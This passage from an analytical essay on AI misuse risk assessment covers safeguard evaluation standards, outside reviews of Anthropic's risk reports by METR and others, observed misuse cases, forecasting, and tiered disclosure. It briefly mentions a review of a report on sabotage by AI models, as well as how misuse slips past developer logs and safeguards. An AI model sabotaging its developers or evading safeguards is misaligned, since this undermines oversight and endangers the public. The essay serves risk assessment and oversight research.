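Three kinds of voluntary standard cover parts of this list. The AI Security Institute has published principles for evaluating misuse safeguards. A developer that follows them states what its safeguards must achieve and against whom, describes the safeguards, collects evidence that they work, and plans how to reassess them after release. But the institute later wrote that deciding which measurements to use, and what values they should reach for a given level of risk, remained a key challenge. Clymer and colleagues' uplift model was one attempt to address it.

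The second standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), covers tests of dangerous abilities. It is a checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, developed with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. A report that meets it gives the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, an example question, the number of runs, the uncertainty and a human score for comparison. It also gives the results that would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, and the conditions that would prove its conclusions wrong. An unusual and useful requirement is that the developer says how long its staff had to interpret the results before release.

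McCaslin and colleagues stress that their standard concerns the quality of reporting, not the quality of the test or of any conclusion about risk. It mainly covers benchmarks, which made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Epoch AI found that benchmarks were also the only evaluations whose published results outsiders could clearly interpret. Trials with human participants are probably more useful for estimating harm, but their results are reported less clearly.

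Notations such as Goal Structuring Notation and Claims-Arguments-Evidence represent a safety argument as a diagram. The diagram shows which evidence supports which claim and, in some versions, which doubts remain.

| Item in the record | Safeguard principles | STREAM | Argument notations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version and safeguards | Yes | Yes | If stated as context |
| Threat model | Yes | Yes | If stated as context |
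| Baseline data | No | Human scores on the same test | No |
| Inputs with sources and ranges | For the safeguards | For the test scores | Sources, but no ranges |
| Calculation of harm | No | No | No |
| Omitted pathways | No | No | Only if someone adds them as doubts |
| Findings that would reopen it | A plan for reassessment | For conclusions about ability | As defeaters, in some versions |

A developer could follow all three and never record how many people attempt an attack, how much damage a successful attack does, or how a test score translates into a chance of success outside the laboratory. These are *N*, *h* and most of *P* in the risk equation.

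Researchers currently document their estimates better than the standards require. SaferAI and Righetti published most of their inputs and sources, so a reader can find the inconsistencies in them.

### What outside reviewers have found

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, shows what a reviewer can find with access to unpublished material. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for its models, so its "very low" risk rating for automated research depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

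Five of the 16 participants initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. But during the review, Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR concluded that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

The survey's wording was a bigger problem. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so if all 16 employees had privately put the chance at 40 percent, the result would have looked the same. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1 percent. Employees also read in the survey's title and introduction that the company would use it to rule a higher risk level in or out, and METR thought this might have nudged them towards reassuring answers.

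METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. Given only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

The review did not cover misuse, and METR did not examine the report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons. But misuse estimates depend on expert judgement at least as heavily as what it did cover, so their records should include the exact questions, the available answers, each person's reply, the number who didn't reply, and any conversation in which someone changed their mind.

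Outside reviews of misuse findings are harder to find. *Review of the CB risk determination*, posted on the forum LessWrong, examines Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel chemical or biological weapon. The reviewers, who had only public evidence, agreed with the conclusion but noted that it rested on the judgement of possibly fewer than ten experts, with just three for chemical weapons.

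The reviewers also suspected that one automated test had underestimated the model, because the people it competed with had two to ten times the resources. The model could use a million tokens, worth about $50, while each person had two to three hours at a wage of $150 to $250 an hour. Those figures alone give a ratio of 6 to 15, so the reviewers presumably also counted the computing hardware available to the model. Readers can question the ratio only because the reviewers reported these figures.

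Anthropic gave outside organisations a nearly final version of Mythos 5.1 to test for other risks, but disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risks. The reviewers recommend that an assessor see all the unpublished data, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion, an approach the biosecurity organisation SecureBio described in a report on a recent Anthropic Risk Report. According to thezvi, Anthropic's oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, could have requested an external review for the August 2026 Risk Report but did not.

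Even a thorough review of a document can't reveal what the company itself doesn't know. No reader of the February report could have discovered the contractor conversations that, according to The Next Web, ran for eleven months without classifiers. An embedded assessor, who works inside the company and can inspect its systems, might have discovered them.

### Testing an estimate against observed misuse

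Developers can compare their estimates with the misuse they detect. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes such misuse in detail. A group linked to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority. An affiliate of an extortion group broke into one software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

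Such cases can correct a threat model. For example, an estimate that attributed campaigns with many victims only to large, skilled teams would need revision, because Anthropic found individuals running them with AI. The cases are much less useful for estimating *h*, since they mostly report numbers of records and victims, not financial losses. Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it, but assesses it by speed, scale and depth, which don't give a financial loss.

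The biological cases show how hard it is to check *N* against misuse reports. Anthropic identified about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity in a 30-day period, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. That rate would give more than 400 a year. Righetti's central values imply between two and three attempts a year worldwide by lone attackers. Even if only one in 100 of the efforts Anthropic found were a real attempt, the company alone would see about four a year.

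This doesn't refute Righetti, because the counts measure different things. Anthropic published details of five cases involving working scientists, whom Righetti's model would not necessarily include. In CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, the company says that it can't assert that the scientists intended harm, and that the cases show what the models can do but not that anyone would use this ability for a weapon. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the threat report before its release, went further in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, calling the findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. He may know more than the public does, but the published evidence supports only Anthropic's more cautious description.

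A developer's logs also leave out a lot. For about three weeks, one extortionist used an AI access key stolen from a victim, so the activity would have appeared under the victim's account. Developers who publish a model's weights have no logs of what people do with their copies. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper says anyone can find about 15,000 "uncensored" models on the largest sharing platform.

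Interviews can fill some of these gaps. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, draws on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, who described using major AI systems since 2023 to improve their weapons, tactics and security. None of these uses had led to the kind of mass-casualty attack that safety researchers worry about. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* gives a reason to expect small improvements like these. Terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt, and many of the AI threats analysts anticipate remain hypothetical. Neither source shows how many more people died because of AI, which an estimate needs.

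Police, insurance and incident records come closer to measuring the harm itself. If the estimate in the invented entry is right, the model will raise recorded frauds from 500 to about 790 a year. A rise of about 290 would stand out if the number normally varies by 50 from year to year, but a rise of 40 would not. An analyst would still have to rule out other causes, for example by checking whether types of fraud that AI helps with very little also rose. The incident reports that the EU Code and the state laws require could eventually make such comparisons easier.

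### Predictions made in advance

A dated prediction is a fairer test than an explanation after the event, because the people who made it can't adjust it to fit what happened. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, October 2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack with AI may occur. It counts an attack as major if it causes more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, the same thresholds as the US state laws.

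In his interview with the Harvard Gazette, Casper says that attackers will probably use either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. If they instead used a closed model with several strong layers of protection, developers who rely on safeguard arguments in their safety cases would have to rethink those arguments.

Someone has to define "poor safeguards" before the attack. Once a model has helped to kill 50 people, almost everyone will call its safeguards poor, and a prediction that the model would have poor safeguards will seem correct however good they were. A published list of which current models have poor safeguards would prevent this.

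Predictions about *how* an attack will happen also can't test a yearly probability, because no one can score them until the attack occurs, and then that single event settles most of them at once. Casper's statement that "something's eventually going to happen" has no date, so no number of years without an incident could contradict it. He is more specific about capabilities, suggesting that an open-weight model might match the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026, which people can check within weeks.

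For estimates of harm, yearly questions with numerical answers are more useful. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public forecast financial losses from cybercrime and the chance of a smaller AI harm event. The loss forecasts can be scored whether or not anything dramatic happens. A developer could publish a forecast for each frequent step in its risk model, such as the number of accounts it will ban for attempted fraud, and show each year how far off it was.

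### Why years without a catastrophe prove little

Nobody has yet used AI to cause a catastrophe with a biological weapon. But as with Righetti's baseline, years without a catastrophe are weak evidence for telling a small yearly probability from one ten times larger. Suppose an analyst initially considers yearly probabilities of 1 percent and 0.1 percent equally likely. The table shows how the analyst should revise that opinion after years without a catastrophe.

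| Years without a catastrophe | Chance of this if the yearly probability is 1% | Chance of this if it is 0.1% | Analyst's confidence in 1% afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 50% |
| 3 | 97% | 99.7% | 49% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 48% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% | 39% |
| 300 | 5% | 74% | 6% |

Three years without an incident change the analyst's confidence by less than one percentage point. If the yearly probability of an incident is 1 percent, it would take 299 years for the chance of seeing no incidents to fall below 5 percent.

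The real record is even weaker evidence than the table suggests, because the probability changes over time. *Dark Speculation* (2025) describes Holden Karnofsky's argument that few people have had both the skill to make a biological weapon and the wish to use one, and that AI could give the skill to those who already have the wish. If he is right, we can learn little about the current risk from the decades before capable AI, and each stronger model or change in safeguards makes even last year's evidence less relevant.

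A lack of reports is much stronger evidence when the event would be common and visible. METR could reasonably treat months without reports of Opus 4.6 automating research as evidence that it couldn't, because many users would have noticed that ability. The same reasoning works for invoice fraud, where a large effect should appear in police records within a year. For an epidemic, the best substitute is evidence about earlier steps, such as foiled plots and suspicious orders for materials, which occur more often than the catastrophe itself.

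### Secrecy and public checking

Publishing everything in a record would help attackers as well as critics. For example, a list of success rates for each stage of a biological attack would show attackers where they most need help. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, therefore proposes different levels of disclosure for different audiences. A public report gives the general design of a test and one example question, with hazardous details such as the name of a virus removed. If the benchmark is already public, the report gives the methods in full.

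Much of a harm estimate does not need to be kept confidential, because attackers gain almost nothing from learning the assumed number of attempts, the damage per success, the number of experts or the formula. In the earlier example of a three-step attack, a developer could publish the overall 2 percent chance of success and its range but keep the individual steps confidential. Readers could still check the rest of the calculation and see how much the result depends on the 2 percent.

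Someone other than the developer should then confirm that the hidden steps produce the published figure. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and including a statement from it in the model report. The statement would be most useful if it also listed what the third party did not check.

For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the complete report alongside the public version. It judged the redactions on their scope, the reasons given, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the hidden text affected any of METR's disagreements. Anthropic also completed a checklist confirming assumptions that METR's conclusions depended on, although METR could not publish the answers. The review concerned sabotage by AI models, but its procedure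 would suit misuse too.

METR found the redactions reasonable, but asked Anthropic to summarise redacted information about how much more computing power had gone into a newer model. Anthropic added some of that information to the public report. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. The review therefore improved the report, which a critic who sees only the finished version can't do.

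The weak point is the company's control over what the reviewer publishes. Anthropic could redact sensitive passages from the May 2026 review or veto its publication. It did neither, and METR wants companies to be able only to redact in future. As long as companies can veto reviews, readers can't tell whether the favourable ones are typical or just the ones companies allowed. Anthropic did let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would at least have noticed if the review had never appeared.

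A private reviewer also can't check every input. Intelligence agencies may hold the evidence needed to estimate whether two people a year or two hundred would attempt a biological attack, and they would not share it with a non-profit. A government institute with security clearances could compare the developer's number with that evidence and publish only whether the number falls within a plausible range.
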